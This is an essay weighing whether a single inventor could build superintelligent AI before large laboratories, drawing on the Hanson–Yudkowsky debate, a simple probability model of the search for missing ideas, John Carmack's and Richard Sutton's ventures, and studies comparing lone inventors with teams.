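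In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Hanson's list of factors was about firms making products like lawnmowers and mobile phones, but several of them apply here. Leaks narrow the gap because others copy the leader, and common standards narrow it by making leaked ideas easier to use. The gap also narrows when firms need inputs from one another, because a firm that supplies the winner shares in its gains. With more competitors, the best one is further above the average but closer to the second best. A long lead is therefore less likely if, as Byrnes suggests, tens of thousands of people could train a superintelligence.

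Some historical evidence supported Hanson. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but neither the first farmers nor the first industrialists did anything similar. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added a few, including how quickly a competitor's output improves its own work. He thought that factor explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's tools did not. It helps a lone inventor only after the self-improvement threshold, and the inventor still has to get there first.

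Leaks hurt a lone inventor less than they hurt a company. A person who publishes nothing and employs nobody has fewer ways to leak an idea than a laboratory whose staff change jobs and talk to their friends. The inventor can also read thousands of other people's papers, which makes it fairly easy to keep up with published research. Getting ahead of it is harder, and the companies now keep much of their best work to themselves.

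Tomasik quotes Anders Sandberg's argument that a small group might be unable to get far ahead of everybody else "in all areas" because it lacks the specialists, and hiring them would make it a large group. Tomasik also quotes Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do vastly better than another. Hanson thinks a project could outclass the rest at learning in general only by outclassing them at hundreds of separate kinds of learning, which a small project would struggle to do.

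Sandberg's argument depends on the word "all". An inventor who can get ordinary skill in 50 areas from AI agents needs to be ahead in only one, if it is the one that matters. One lead would be enough if intelligence has a simple(ish) core, as Byrnes thinks. If Hanson is right about the hundreds of kinds of learning, agents would only bring the inventor level with everyone else in each of them.

### When one insight is missing

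Even if AI lacks only one insight, a lone inventor is unlikely to have it first. Thousands of well-paid researchers work on the problem full-time, and they can test ideas on more chips than an individual will ever use. Working out the details of the insight might also take a laboratory a few weeks and one person a year or more, so to finish first, the inventor would need to have the idea long before anyone at a laboratory did.

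Newcomers that beat established companies are poor evidence that one person could finish first, though optimists often cite them. Two graduate students started Google, whose method of ranking web pages did better than Yahoo's directory. SpaceX was landing and reusing rockets while Lockheed Martin was still discarding its own, but it had thousands of employees when it first landed a rocket from an orbital flight. Both cases are good evidence that a rich organisation can miss an important idea.

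Byrnes replies that simple discoveries sometimes come very late, however large the rewards for making them. His examples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo bat", which became popular in American baseball in 2025. The bat's thickest part is nearer to where players usually hit the ball. Professionals had been swinging bats for well over a century, with millions of dollars at stake, before Aaron Leanhardt, a former physicist working for the New York Yankees, developed the shape.

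His other example, which he calls arguable, is the nuclear chain reaction. It couldn't have come much earlier, because physicists didn't know enough about the atom, and Byrnes suggests that a similar gap in knowledge may be delaying the next kind of AI. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction by himself in 1933, but he didn't know of any element that would sustain one. At the end of 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split. Within a few months, groups in Paris and New York, Szilard among them, had shown that each split releases more neutrons, which can go on to split other atoms. He asked the others to keep their results secret, but the Paris group published. His five-year lead gave him almost no advantage once the missing fact was public, and building the bomb took more than 100,000 people.

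Byrnes's examples show that people can overlook a good idea for years even when they would benefit from it. They are much weaker evidence about who will notice it. If thousands of experts have overlooked something, there may be no way to predict who will see it, and then it makes sense to treat the discovery as a kind of lottery.

### A share of the search

In the simplest version of such a lottery, each searcher has a constant chance per day of finding the missing idea. Call that chance the searcher's weight, w. Then

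chance of being first = w ÷ (total weight of all searchers)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people are working alone and that each has a weight of 1. The laboratories have a total weight of 100,000, which could be 5,000 researchers who are each 20 times as likely to succeed as a loner because they have more chips and better colleagues. The combined weight is 110,000. Any particular loner has one chance in 110,000 of being first, but the chance that some loner is first is 10,000 ÷ 110,000, or about 9 per cent.

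Two people can disagree about lone inventors and both be right. A given amateur has no realistic hope of making the discovery, with a chance of one in 110,000, but we shouldn't be too surprised if some unknown person makes it, because the chance of that is 9 per cent.

The model leaves out the time between having the idea and building the machine. Suppose the laboratories alone would take 11 years on average to find the idea and could use it at once, while a loner needs three years to turn it into a working AI. The chance that the laboratories don't find it during those three years is e^(−3/11), or about 76 per cent. The loners' joint chance of finishing first therefore falls from 9 per cent to 7 per cent. If a loner needed ten years, it would fall to under 4 per cent.

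The number of missing ideas makes a far bigger difference. If there are six, as Carmack guessed, and everyone publishes, the chance that a loner supplies the last one is still 9 per cent. But the strict scenario requires one person to do all the new human work, and so to find all six. A given loner's chance of doing that is (1/110,000)⁶, less than one in 10³⁰. This figure is much too low, because the model gives every loner the same ability, and a person who has found one idea is probably unusually good at finding the next. Still, the odds get worse with each extra idea, however talented the person is. Somebody with a 2 per cent chance at each of six ideas would find all of them about once in 16 billion tries.

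The model also assumes that searchers don't learn from one another and that two people looking in the same place are twice as likely to find something as one. But a thousand researchers trying small variations on the same design may duplicate much of one another's work. Carmack based his argument for working independently on this kind of duplication.

### Carmack's bet

In 2023 Carmack told Dallas Innovates that he saw a surprising "groupthink" among the big AI companies. OpenAI had released an image generator, then Google, then Facebook. Each could reproduce the others' work within a couple of months, because they all hired from the same pool of academic researchers. He thought they were doing a great job, but said nobody knew whether their direction led to AGI.

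Carmack compared the situation to training a neural network. Training starts from random numbers and makes small improvements, so it can get stuck at a solution that is far from the best but that no small change improves. Researchers sometimes guard against this by training several networks from different random starting points. Carmack described himself as one of these starting points. He was reading work from the 1970s, 80s and 90s that he thought might have failed only because it was done on one-megahertz computers.

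The search model gives a rough value for this strategy, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the missing idea is a fashionable one and a 20 per cent chance that it is unfashionable. The laboratories put 99 per cent of their effort into fashionable ideas, which leaves a weight of 1,000 for the rest, and all 10,000 loners work on unfashionable ones. A laboratory then finds the idea if it is fashionable, and a loner finds it first ten times out of eleven if it isn't. The chance that one of the loners finds it first is therefore 0.2 × 10/11, or 18 per cent, twice what it was before. A given loner's chance also doubles, to one in 55,000. But if the laboratories' progress stopped, they could move thousands of researchers to the unfashionable ideas within months.

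Carmack put his own odds at a couple of per cent. Under the original assumptions, somebody with a 2 per cent chance would need the weight of more than 2,200 ordinary loners. His estimate was therefore very confident, although he has an exceptional record and had raised 20 million dollars. He defended the bet by its payoff. If AGI is worth a trillion dollars, a 2 per cent chance of it is worth 20 billion, a thousand times what his investors had put in. He said he could think like that only because he wasn't worried about being ruined.

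His habits suited the work. He had trained himself to try to destroy each new idea quickly instead of protecting it, and he turned down an almost certain billion-dollar business in games because it would have distracted him. But he told Dallas Innovates that he might find "two super-clever things" and then team up with somebody. He also planned to stop working alone long before superintelligence. Once there was an AI like a toddler, which could learn but couldn't yet multiply, he expected an army of engineers, psychologists and scientists to take over its development.

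Richard Sutton became a collaborator at Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, in September 2023, according to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) announcement *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). Sutton is the principal founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The two men wanted a genuine AI prototype by 2030. Carmack complained in the announcement that the field had plenty of money, chips and data but was "still dominated by fashions".

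Carmack had a team of six by the time of the talk described in Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*. They had a robot learning old Atari games through a camera and a joystick, rather than concentrating on language models. Programs had long since mastered nearly all of these games in simulation, but a simulated game waits for the player to choose a move. Carmack wanted a program that could learn while things kept happening, as they do in the real world.

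*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment. All five authors, including Carmack and Sutton, listed Keen as an affiliation. Three small motors move an ordinary joystick, a camera watches the screen, and the whole set-up costs less than 1,000 dollars. It reacts in about 165 milliseconds, much like a person, not counting the time the program takes to choose a move. The robots practised six games for about 145 hours in total without anyone intervening. The experiments showed that a program can learn directly on such a robot, and that it can play much worse when conditions differ even slightly from those in which it learned.

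This is careful work on a real weakness of current AI, and one person could easily afford it. But the robot is still very far from matching a toddler. Much of the paper is about worn gears, loose screws and a joystick that the robot moved too roughly, which gives some idea of how much time a small team can lose to such problems.

A few weeks later, in July, Sutton and Khurram Javed, the paper's first author, left Keen to start Oak Lab, according to Nichols (2026) in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They hope to build an AI with a trillion learned numbers that learns continuously on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton praising Carmack and explaining that he and Javed wanted "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Sutton thinks today's deep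 learning is weak and inefficient and needs fundamentally new ideas.

Carmack was probably the best-known person to begin something like the one-person scenario, and within a year of those interviews he had a senior partner. The partner then left with another colleague. Having two small laboratories may add variety to the search. But these people have chosen to work with others even though they believe that few ideas are missing, that the program will be short and that training needn't be expensive.

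### What studies of invention have found

The best-known comparison of lone inventors with teams is *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi. It covered 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents and used later citations to measure influence. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Two-author papers received 1.3 times as many citations as single-author papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s.

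A pair that gets 1.74 times the citations gets only 0.87 times as many per person, so two people working separately might do slightly better in total. Teams had a clearer advantage in exceptional work. By the end of the period, a team's paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. The typical team had fewer than six members, so team size alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But people may form teams around their most promising ideas, and teams tend to have more money, so we can't tell from these figures how the same idea would have fared with one author.

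In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones proposed a reason for the trend, with an argument much like Sandberg's. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and people respond by studying for longer, specialising more and working together. Jones tested this on American patents, using the inventors' dates of birth. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, teams grew by about 17 per cent, and inventors became about 6 per cent less likely to move into a different field.

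Over 40 years, those rates add about two and a half years to the age at which an inventor starts and make teams nearly 90 per cent larger. The later start hardly matters to someone who can give the problem a whole career. People seem to have coped with the growth of knowledge mainly by dividing it among themselves, which a lone inventor cannot do. These data predate AI agents, which may reduce the burden by supplying knowledge that would otherwise take a person years to learn. It is too early to know whether that will reverse the trend.

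Lone inventors had more failures and fewer breakthroughs than teams in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming's study of more than half a million patents. Those who didn't belong to any organisation did worst. The study looked separately at the patents that later inventors cited most and those with almost no influence, because an inventor with no colleagues to talk them out of a strange idea might produce more of both, which an average could hide. Teams did better partly because their members had more varied experience and partly because they knew more people. Varied experience helped more in weeding out poor inventions than in producing great ones.

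This is probably the most damaging study for the one-person scenario, because it contradicts the idea that working alone is riskier but produces better results when it succeeds. Patents are limited evidence, however, because most are for improvements to products, and an inventor who keeps a discovery secret doesn't appear in the data.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They used more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and measured whether each one had replaced the work it was based on. The measure is

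D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its sources, D is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A value near 1 means people have stopped citing the earlier work, and a value near −1 means the new paper mostly drew attention to its sources.

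As teams grew from one person to 50, disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Single authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, and their papers were 72 per cent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 per cent. That fits Carmack's hope that an outsider might open up a new direction.

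Later critics found two problems with the measure. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer over time. The more sources a paper lists, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them too, which lowers D whether or not the paper is original. Vincent Holst and colleagues found another problem in a later study that used the same measure. If a database is missing a paper's references, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it. These problems make the 72 per cent less secure than the size of the data set suggests, though they don't show that small teams are unoriginal.

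Both patterns could be real, because replacing an old idea is different from building something large. A superintelligence would require doing both. Landmark AI papers divide in roughly this way. Frank Rosenblatt alone wrote the 1958 paper on the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and Sutton alone wrote a 1988 paper on a central method of reinforcement learning. The LSTM paper had two authors in 1997, AlexNet's had three in 2012 and the transformer's had eight in 2017. Papers reporting large systems had more authors, with 20 for AlphaGo in 2016, 31 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 67 for Google's PaLM in 2022.

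Lone authors have built working systems as well as written about theory. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used Sutton's method to build TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. He published it under his name alone, and it ran on the computers of the time. The first GPT paper, in 2018, had four authors. The GPT-3 paper, two years later, described nearly the same design with about 1,500 times as many learned numbers, and it had eight times as many authors. The additional people were there mostly because the system was so much larger, so their number is weak evidence of how many people a small system would need.
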